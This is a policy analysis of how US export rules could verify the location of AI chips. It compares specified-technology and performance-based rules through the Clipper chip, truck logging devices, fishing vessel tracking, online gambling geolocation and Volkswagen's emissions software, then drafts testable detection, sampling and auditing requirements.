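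Honest owners might update their chips if they had a reason to. Commerce could, for example, ask a cloud company that wants a license for 10,000 new chips to enroll the 20,000 it already has abroad. Chip makers could include location checks in an update that owners want for other reasons, but they would have to disclose the checks, since a hidden tracking feature would confirm foreign customers' fears.

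Even partial enrollment would help investigators. If owners enrolled 900,000 of a million exported chips and those chips gave acceptable replies, BIS could concentrate on the other 100,000. Many of these would be in storage, out of service or behind strict firewalls. BIS could use sales records to identify the first buyers, and inspectors could start with those who had enrolled the smallest share of their chips.

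Methods that don't involve the chip's software can start immediately on older chips. Auditors can trace documents for a server sold in 2023 just as they can for one sold next year, and inspectors can count both. BIS could also request the return of a chip by serial number, if its registry covered past sales. A performance-based requirement could accept a combination of these methods for older chips and timed replies for new ones. A specified requirement would need a separate provision for each generation of chips, or it would leave out the chips smugglers have had the most time to move.

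## How have single-technology and performance rules worked in other fields?

No rule requiring location verification for AI chips has been in force long enough to judge its results. But regulators have faced a similar choice between requiring a specific technology and setting a performance standard in encryption, trucking, fishing, online gambling and car emissions, and both kinds of rule have had serious failures. The kind of rule seems to have mattered less than whether anyone independent tested the product in real use and whether the owner faced any consequences for a failed check.

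### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, a single encryption design for telephones and computers that would protect conversations from eavesdroppers while still letting police carry out authorized wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) gives a first-hand account. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher and kept it secret, and a company called Mykotronx made the chip under a government license. Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government encouraged companies to adopt it by letting them export Clipper products freely, when other products with strong encryption normally needed an arms export license.

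Each chip had its own "unit key", and the government held a copy. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit block of data:

- 32 bits gave the chip's serial number.
- 80 bits held the key to that conversation, encrypted with the unit key.
- 16 bits held a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the conversation key, which let the receiving chip reject a faulty block.

Police who intercepted the block could read the serial number, obtain the unit key from two agencies that each held a share of it, and decrypt the conversation.

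Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a way around this in 1994. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the block's checksum, not whether the block contained the real conversation key. The 16-bit checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a user would find a false block that passed after roughly that many random attempts. The conversation would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. Each extra bit would have doubled the work, so a 64-bit checksum would have made the search about 280 trillion times longer, but the serial number and key left room for only 16 bits.

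The flaw in Clipper let users block the government's access to their communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which compares the Chip Security Act to Clipper, instead says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the government's backdoor. The actual flaw is more relevant to smuggling, because a smuggler also wants a device that passes the check while defeating its purpose.

Responding to Blaze's draft, NIST (1994) said the design had met its basic objective and pointed out that private companies could choose whether to use it. Almost none did. AT&T was the only company to build a full product, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. The government had persuaded AT&T to drop ordinary encryption and promised to buy a significant number of the devices. Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved Clipper. Software was making encryption almost free, while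 Clipper required a special chip, and the government's collection of keys would have been an obvious target for spies.

Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence that customers would reject location checks. Clipper's customers could buy something else or nothing, but a mandate would apply to every covered chip, and the alternatives to American AI chips are much less powerful. A timed reply also reveals far less than a key to someone's conversations. Clipper is good evidence against secret designs, though. The NSA had plenty of expertise, but an outsider still found the flaw within a year by experimenting through the chip's standard interface.

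### Electronic logging devices in trucks

US rules limit how long truck drivers can work, and since 2017 most drivers who keep a log have had to do so with an electronic device. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) publishes functional specifications, which describe what a device must do without naming a product, and manufacturers certify their own devices. The rule attracted many suppliers. The approved list had 955 devices in July 2026, according to Land Line's *Can FMCSA actually fix the ELD system?* (2026).

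Some of those suppliers were selling ways to cheat. FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80 percent more than the year before (FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026)). On November 12, 2026, it removed 133 at once, a record equal to about one-seventh of the July list. It revoked 121 of these, and providers withdrew the other 12. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst*, lists some of the agency's allegations:

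- Trucking companies could call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods.
- Providers uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.
- Some logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 miles per hour. A 260-mile trip takes four hours at 65 miles per hour, but a log that doubles the speed records only two.

Drivers at one 200-truck company said in sworn declarations that their electronic logging device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra driving hours. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that the makers of two devices revoked in May shared an address and owners with the maker of the device linked to those allegations. The maker's certificate gave no assurance in such cases, because the customer was paying for a device that did not record hours accurately.

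Revoking a device did not always remove it for good. FMCSA said that self-certification had made it easy to register a revoked device again, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. One product lost its approval in January 2026, regained it a week later and lost it again in July. Revocation also disrupts honest customers. In one notice, FMCSA gives trucking companies up to 60 days to replace a revoked device and tells them to go back to paper logs or logging software in the meantime. A regulator that withdraws a method has to accept a weaker check for a while or stop lawful business.

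In December 2025 the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) announced stricter vetting of electronic logging devices (ELDs). The initial review covers contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device (FleetOwner, *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting for truck drivers*, 2025). Lockridge noted in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (2025) that the changes did not include third-party testing. Pictures of a device cannot show whether a support line deletes driving time from its records. In *Securing Our Roads* (2026), the US Department of Transportation still listed stronger vetting among its next steps, along with a crackdown on trucking companies that hide behind shell companies.

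The American Trucking Associations' November 2026 plan calls for independent certification of electronic logging devices, which Canada already has, and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). Oversight is just as necessary as certification, because a laboratory could approve a sound device whose maker later started selling edited logs. The plan cites an analysis in which fleets with tampering violations had a 56 percent higher rate of reportable crashes. This does not prove that tampering caused the crashes, since a careless company may both tamper with its logs and have more crashes.

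A chip rule would run the same risk if it let hundreds of small auditors and software companies sell verification to the companies they check. The risk is smaller if a few large chip designers provide the method, since BIS could examine each one closely. Trucks are also easier to check than chips, because an officer can stop a truck on the road and compare its log with its location, but BIS cannot do that with a server in a foreign warehouse.

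### Satellite tracking of fishing vessels

In many US fisheries, boats must carry a type of satellite tracking unit that the National Marine Fisheries Service has approved. Several companies may sell approved units, but every unit must meet the agency's technical requirements, so the rule is close to a specified requirement. In the northeastern fisheries, a unit normally reports the boat's position at least once an hour and must not accept false positions.

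Approving a unit cannot stop a captain from cutting its power or covering its antenna with metal. Some boats may fish for only a limited number of days each year, and the northeastern rules therefore count any time without the unit's hourly signal against that limit. The exception is when the evidence shows an unavoidable failure while the boat was in port or out of the fishery. For a boat with 24 days, two days without a signal would use up a twelfth of the year's fishing. An owner with a legitimate reason to switch the unit off can apply for an exemption of at least 30 days.

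The agency doesn't have to prove what the boat did while its unit wasn't transmitting, which would often be impossible. The owner has a reason to keep the unit working and to repair it quickly.

This works because the agency can take away something the boat's owner values. As with company attestations, a large cloud company also has something to lose, but a shell company does not. Boats also return to port, where officials can inspect them, while a smuggled chip may never return to a country where BIS can do so.

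### Location checks in online gambling

New Jersey allows people to bet online only while they are physically inside the state. Operators buy or build technology to check this, and the state can fine the companies responsible when it fails. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a performance-based requirement for location.

GeoComply sells location checks to gambling companies, but its paper on chips includes no results from that business. GeoComply and the American Security Fund instead cite financial sanctions as the precedent. The Treasury recommends using location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and according to the paper, US authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over five years for serving them. The fines show that the government takes the rule seriously, but they don't measure how often location checks catch anyone.

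New Jersey's enforcement cases are more informative, though there are few of them:

- In February 2014, three months after online gambling began there, the state caught Vinh Dao betting from outside its borders. He eventually gave up all but $2,500 of the nearly $93,000 in his accounts. infonews.ca described this as apparently the largest such case in more than five years.
- In July 2018 a gambler in Nevada changed data in his browser so that he appeared to be in New Jersey, according to GGB News' *GIG Fined in New Jersey for Out of State Online Bet*. He lost $29. The state fined Gaming Innovation Group, which ran the location check, $25,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. levies $25K fine against casino for allowing online gaming* (2019)).
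- Six people outside the state got into a betting site after its supplier, GAN, activated software in an Android app (Gaming Intelligence's *New Jersey regulator fines GAN over geolocation failures*).

These are only the cases that came to light, so they cannot be used to estimate the probability of detection, but they show two ways a check can fail. The Nevada gambler succeeded because the site trusted information he could edit, which is also the weakness of using GPS for chips. GAN's failure followed a change to its software, so a test of one version of a method is weak evidence about the next.

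The 2018 fine, about 860 times what the gambler lost, was imposed on the company that ran the check. A system check had found the flaw in the site's first week, and the company says the flaw was quickly reported to the regulator. A performance-based rule should encourage companies to find and report flaws this quickly.

A major difference is that a gambling site can refuse a bet when it cannot confirm where the player is, while a smuggled chip keeps working when it stops replying. To work the same way, a chip would have to shut down without a successful check. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require this sort of geofencing. Chip smugglers can also justify more effort to evade checks, because the $93,000 in Dao's accounts would buy only two or three H100s at the price used earlier.

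### Volkswagen's emissions software

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car can emit but lets the manufacturer choose how to meet the limit. Every car sold needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The certification test ran the car through a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory.

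Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, the vehicles with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with larger engines up to nine times.

A small university study exposed the difference. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable equipment in three cars and drove them around California. A California government laboratory also ran the standard test on two of the cars. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a later presentation by the same team (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), identifies the models.

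| Car | Emissions in the laboratory | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The study received about $69,000 in funding. Its sponsor, the International Council on Clean Transportation, wanted to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were achievable and was not looking for fraud. The team drove the cars in spring 2013, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the software in September 2015. The company later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

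EPA had already sued Volkswagen in 1974 over devices that defeated emissions controls on 1973 models, and the company settled for $120,000, according to Carder and colleagues. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make them more responsive, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then EPA's largest enforcement settlement, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

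A specified requirement might not have prevented the Volkswagen fraud. The cars already had emissions controls that worked in the laboratory, so an inspector looking for the equipment would have found it. The test's weakness was that the company could predict it. In September 2015, EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, and Carder and colleagues suggested measuring emissions on the road and using "surprise" driving patterns. The BMW's results also support the performance rule, because they suggest that a manufacturer could come close to meeting the limit in ordinary driving, although one car is a small sample.

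Chip makers have less to gain from cheating on a test than Volkswagen did, because a location check only slightly reduces a chip's performance. Exporters are a greater concern, because an exporter that could recognize the government's test chips could investigate those promptly and ignore the rest.

### Which conditions favored each kind of rule?

Performance rules worked best where someone could observe the result without relying on the company. For example, a New Jersey official can cross into Pennsylvania and try to place a bet, and a university team can measure a car's exhaust. The Clipper chip's result was much harder to observe because police would have discovered a false block only when they tried to decrypt a particular call. When failures are that hard to detect, a regulator has more reason to specify a design and examine it thoroughly, as long as outsiders can examine it too.

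Both kinds of rule need independent testing. Truck devices had too little of it at the start, and Volkswagen's cars passed an official test for years because the test conditions were predictable. The West Virginia team's budget shows that a useful test in real conditions can be cheap when the product is easy to obtain. A regulator should probably spend less on one elaborate test and more on repeating simpler ones without warning.

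Blaze's trick worked on every Clipper chip, which made Clipper a common target of the kind described earlier. A fixed performance test has the same weakness, because an opponent can adapt by studying the test instead of the device. Flexibility creates a different problem when customers want the product to fail. The trucking rule let customers choose among hundreds of suppliers, and some suppliers competed to help them cheat. A short list of independently tested methods would have made cheating harder while leaving customers some choice.

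**Both kinds of rule need a regulator with enough expertise.** The regulator needs much of that expertise at the start if it specifies a requirement, to choose a sound design, but needs it continually under a performance rule, to test new products and notice when old ones stop working. The work grows with the number of suppliers. FMCSA had to oversee nearly a thousand devices and struggled to keep revoked ones off its list. BIS is short of staff too, so it could manage a performance rule more easily if only a few methods qualified.

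Fishing regulators reduced the expertise they needed by automatically penalizing vessels whose tracking units stop transmitting. They can act on a missing signal without first working out how the captain disabled the unit. Neither a specified design nor a performance target creates such a penalty by itself, and the penalty works only on owners who still need something from the government.

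## What would a testable performance requirement contain?

The Chip Security Act requires "reliable verification" but does not say what share of diversions a method must detect. An exporter whose method misses one diversion in 20 and another whose method misses one in three could both claim to meet the requirement, and BIS would have no numerical standard for rejecting either claim. The act's phrase "significant confidence" has the same problem, since it might mean 95 percent to a statistician and 51 percent to a lawyer.

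Researchers use similar language. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as determining "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. That is clear enough for a policy paper, but a laboratory could not test a method against it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, comes closer to a testable requirement. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A rule would still have to specify how accurate and how secure the method must be.

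### A fuller draft

The performance-based draft given earlier set a detection probability, a time limit and a false alarm rate but left much else open. A fuller version, again with invented numbers, might read:

> The exporter shall use an approved method that covers at least 98 percent of the chips it has exported under license. In independent tests, the method must detect at least 95 percent of attempts to move ten or more chips out of the licensed country, within 30 days of the move. It must raise a false alarm in no more than one in 1,000 checks on chips that have not moved. If a chip fails a check or does not respond, its owner has seven days to restore contact and another 14 to show the chip to an auditor. After that, BIS shall approve no further exports to the owner until the owner accounts for the chip.

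This draft defines the event as chips leaving the licensed country. That would include a stop in a third country, which the act's main requirement could miss, but not a sale to another company in the same country. With a minimum of ten chips, the exporter doesn't have to detect the theft of a single chip. But a smuggler could take nine at a time without meeting the minimum, so the rule should add up losses over a year.

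The overall detection rate depends on coverage. A method that covers 98 percent of chips and detects 95 percent of diversions among them detects about 93 percent overall, if smugglers choose chips at random. If the exporter exempted a fifth of its chips because they were in air-gapped data centers, the rate would fall to 76 percent, or lower if smugglers sought out the exempt chips.

The time limit determines how much a smuggler can ship before anyone notices. In the Super Micro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. A method that took six months to detect the first shipment would have helped investigators afterwards but would not have stopped the later shipments. A method that took thirty days might have stopped some of them.

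The last clause works like the fishing rule that counts time when a boat's tracking unit isn't transmitting against the boat's permitted days. It also defines, in days, the "reasonable time" for repairs that the June 2026 amendment mentions.

### How many chips must an auditor check?

Timed replies can cover every connected chip, but an inspector can examine only a sample. If 1 percent of a large fleet is missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being in place. The chance that an auditor checks *n* chips and finds them all in place is therefore:

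> chance of noticing nothing = 0.99<sup>n</sup>

For 299 chips, this is just under 0.05. An auditor who wants to be 95 percent sure of noticing the loss must therefore check 299 chips. The size of the fleet hardly matters. The number is 299 for a million chips and about 258 for a thousand. The share of chips that is missing matters far more:

| Share of fleet missing | Missing chips in a fleet of a million | Random checks needed to be 95% sure |
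|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 |

In a fleet of a million chips, a 1 percent threshold allows 10,000 chips, worth $375 million at $37,500 each, to disappear before the auditor is likely to notice. CNAS (2023) suggested that enforcement should ideally hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year in total. Noticing a loss of 100 chips from a million would take about 30,000 random checks. Regulators who want to detect losses that small need a method that covers nearly every chip, with inspections as a backup.

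The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every missing chip and draws the sample from the whole fleet. If replicas fool the auditor one time in five, the sample has to grow from 299 chips to 373. Checking 299 chips in one building reveals nothing about the others, so auditing a fleet spread across 200 buildings could require visits to most of them.

The auditor should draw the sample from the chip maker's sales records, not from the company's own inventory. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that an export audit is only as reliable as the data it uses, and that end-use certificates are only statements by the parties themselves.

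### How many false alarms are tolerable?

Suppose timed messages check 100,000 properly located chips every week, and 0.1 percent of the checks wrongly report a problem. That produces 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. BIS could not send an inspector after every alarm. It makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

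But at the half hour per alarm assumed earlier, phone calls and log checks would take up little more than one person's time. The rule should therefore require these checks first and reserve visits for alarms that remain unexplained.

Repeating a failed check the next day could greatly reduce the number of alarms. If the two failures were independent, only about five chips a year would fail both times. Often they won't be independent, because a firewall that blocks the first message will probably block the second. If half of the failures persisted, 2,600 alarms a year would remain. Testers should therefore measure the false alarm rate on real customers' networks, with the same retries that the method will use in practice.

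The tests for false alarms and detection should also use the same settings. An exporter could reduce false alarms from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur by accepting any reply within 20 milliseconds, but a reply that slow could also come from a chip in China. If the exporter could use different settings for the two tests, it could pass both with a method that was useless at either setting.

### Who could test the methods?

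BIS has the legal authority to approve methods but little capacity to test them. According to Grunewald, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. BIS would probably struggle to run a testing program when it already struggles to make its existing checks.

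NIST, the federal standards institute, is better suited to laboratory work. It could write the test procedure, check how chips protect their keys and measure how accurately landmarks estimate distance. NIST already helps run a program in which accredited private laboratories test encryption products at the manufacturers' expense, and a chip program could work the same way. But NIST does not investigate smuggling, so it would contribute less to a test of whether inspectors notice a warehouse full of replicas.

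Private auditors could do the fieldwork. Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-accredited firm. The auditor would submit a plan for BIS to approve, and BIS could penalize the auditor for failing to carry it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, or new specialists could apply for accreditation. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it.

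The proposal also sets a measurable target, a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would meet it, as long as auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of what the chips cost.

That comes to about $3,000 per inspection, a tenth of the rough estimate of $29,000 given earlier for a visit by BIS staff. Even at the higher price, the program would cost about $24 million, or 0.05 percent of the chips' value, so the proposal does not depend on the lower estimate.

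The choice of "a random chip" is a more serious weakness. Most chips are in large data centers, while smugglers often buy through small companies. Suppose auditors detect every diversion from large sites, which hold 900,000 chips, but only half the diversions from small sites, which hold the other 100,000. They would meet the 95 percent target while missing half the diversions from the sites where smuggling is most likely. A performance requirement should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each type of site, as well as an average.

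### Testing a method against people trying to beat it

IAPS points out that a location method must be reliable, fairly accurate, and secure against owners with a strong motive to give false information. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure that security, because a method might correctly locate a thousand chips with honest owners and still fail when an owner tries to falsify a chip's location.

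In an adversarial test, a team independent of the exporter would receive some chips, a budget and a few months to move them without detection. To avoid sending chips to China, the testers could declare another country off-limits for the exercise, although its network connections would differ from China's.

A method would have to detect 59 out of 59 staged diversions, or 92 out of 93, to show with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 95 percent of diversions. A smaller test could easily mislead, because a method that detects only 80 percent of diversions has about a one-in-nine chance of detecting ten out of ten.

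The team also has to try different tricks. If 59 attempts to delay a chip's replies fail, BIS still learns little about what would happen if someone extracted the chip's key. BIS should rate a method by the trick it detects least often, not by its average, since smugglers will choose the trick that works. A method that detected every attempt of three kinds but only 60 percent of a fourth would get a rating of 60 percent, although its average would be 90.

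The team should also report what each trick cost, because some cost far more than others. In the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress drafted a certification rule for secure chips. It requires security features that are costly to defeat, for example because the cost rises with the number of chips. BIS could quantify this by asking what it would cost to defeat the method on one chip and on 1,000.

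Approval should not be permanent. Burga's draft would require exporters to report immediately any evidence that someone had circumvented a certified feature, and would let BIS revoke the certification. BIS could also retest each method every year and after any major software change. A short test should be enough for minor updates, because retesting each one in full would discourage companies from fixing flaws.

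Each approval should list the assumptions behind the method. Tee and Happel are concerned that keys could be extracted. If a smuggler found a cheap way to do this, BIS could look up all the methods that assume keys are safe and suspend them together.

The rule also needs a plan for chips already in use when BIS suspends a method. It could give companies 60 days to install a fix or switch to another approved method, with random inspections in the meantime. Without such a plan, BIS might hesitate to suspend a method used on a million chips.

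### When exporters pay the auditors

An auditor who reports a missing shipment may lose the client. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information* bars a registered export business's employees from auditing it but does not treat payment by the business as a conflict of interest. Under a similar rule for chips, an outside firm that wants the same contract next year would still have a reason to be lenient, and an importer could choose the firm known to be the most lenient.

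BIS could collect the fees and assign auditors at random, so that companies would pay for audits without choosing who did them. It could also repeat a few audits itself. Repeating 5 percent of the 840 annual inspections in the Aarne and Grunewald plan would take 42 visits a year. Better still, BIS could have a cooperative data center secretly remove some chips before an audit to test whether the auditor noticed. An auditor that failed the test could lose its accreditation.

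Nvidia would have a similar conflict of interest if it ran the landmark servers that time chips' replies, because it would be checking on its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. Leaving the job to chip makers, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would probably be faster.

CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. Otherwise, the exporter, the reseller and the data center could each assume that another was responsible.

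Whoever pays, the company that sells a method should not certify it, as makers of truck logging devices do.

### A performance floor with a default method

A regulator could combine the two kinds of rule by setting a minimum performance standard and approving one method in advance. Companies that used the approved method exactly as specified would not need to test it, which would spare small chip designers the cost. A company with a better method could use it once it had passed the test. For example, a large cloud company could seek approval for its own inventory system.

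Timed replies, backed by inspections of chips that don't reply, are the most plausible default. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of CSET's criteria. His team simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. He added that timed replies still had serious limitations.

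CSET instead proposes letting companies start with whichever method they prefer. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best one or keep the choice open. This would avoid naming a default before anyone had tested it at scale, but in the meantime small companies would have to choose a method with little evidence to guide them.

The main dangers of a default are that almost everyone will use it, which again gives attackers a common target, and that BIS will be reluctant to admit its recommended method has failed. The same independent testers should therefore test the default every year and publish whether it still meets the floor. Annual testing would not increase the variety of methods in use, but it would make it harder for BIS to keep the default after someone had defeated it.

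### Stricter methods for high-risk destinations

Another design would specify methods only where diversion is most likely. Exports to high-risk countries might require weekly timed replies and two unannounced inspections a year, while an exporter to Norway could choose any method that meets the minimum performance requirement. Landmarks and inspectors are scarce, so it makes sense to concentrate them where the risk is highest.

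The Bureau of Industry and Security already sorts countries in this way. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies meet certain reporting requirements. Commerce could make the stricter methods a condition of these licenses.

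However, smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China by routes that include Southeast Asia. This supports four of BIS's five choices: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Burga's 2025 list also includes those four, but it adds India and the Philippines and omits Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries, but probably only after evidence of smuggling appears.

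The exemption for American companies has a similar weakness, as the case of Hao Global in Texas suggests.

Random checks in low-risk countries would help BIS notice when smugglers changed their routes. If auditors checked 299 randomly chosen chips across those countries every three months, they would probably notice once 1 percent of all the chips there had disappeared. They might still miss a new route that carried a few hundred chips.

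### Looser export limits for better-verified chips

Conditional export controls use access to foreign markets as the incentive. One license exception let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s a year. In the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, Burga proposed cutting that limit to 200 in higher-risk countries, unless the chips had a "High Security" certification.

The lower cap would make smuggling through shell companies harder. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 H100s in a year would need six companies under a cap of 1,700 but 50 under a cap of 200. Burga says that setting up a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so the extra 44 would still be cheap compared with the chips, which cost about $25,000 each by his figures. The lower cap would help mostly because someone would be more likely to notice a smuggler running 50 shell companies.

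BIS has used this kind of incentive before. In 2016 it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the data met strict encryption requirements, and all the major US cloud companies now offer services that do. But encryption is easier to specify than resistance to smugglers. Under Burga's own draft, exporters would have to satisfy BIS that a chip meets its security goals, partly because precise specifications are hard to write in advance. Chip companies would bear the burden of proof, and NIST and the Defense Department could help BIS judge the evidence. The draft also calls for checks about once a month that focus on avoiding false negatives, meaning smuggled chips that appear to be in an allowed place. Without a required detection rate, an applicant would have to guess how much evidence was enough.

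The most serious risk is that BIS could allow more exports because of a method that later fails, since it can revoke a certification but cannot recover the exported chips. Burga answers that his plan only tightens the rules for uncertified chips, so the worst case would be no worse than the existing limits. That was a good answer in 2025, but the exception belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

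If BIS exempted certified chips from the new license requirement for Malaysia, it would loosen a control that is in force. It could limit the damage by starting with a small exemption, such as 200 chips per company, and raising it each year that the method passed an adversarial test. Chip makers would then have a reason to keep improving their methods after the first approval. Burga would not extend such exemptions to China or Russia, because a government with enough motivation might defeat any of these mechanisms.
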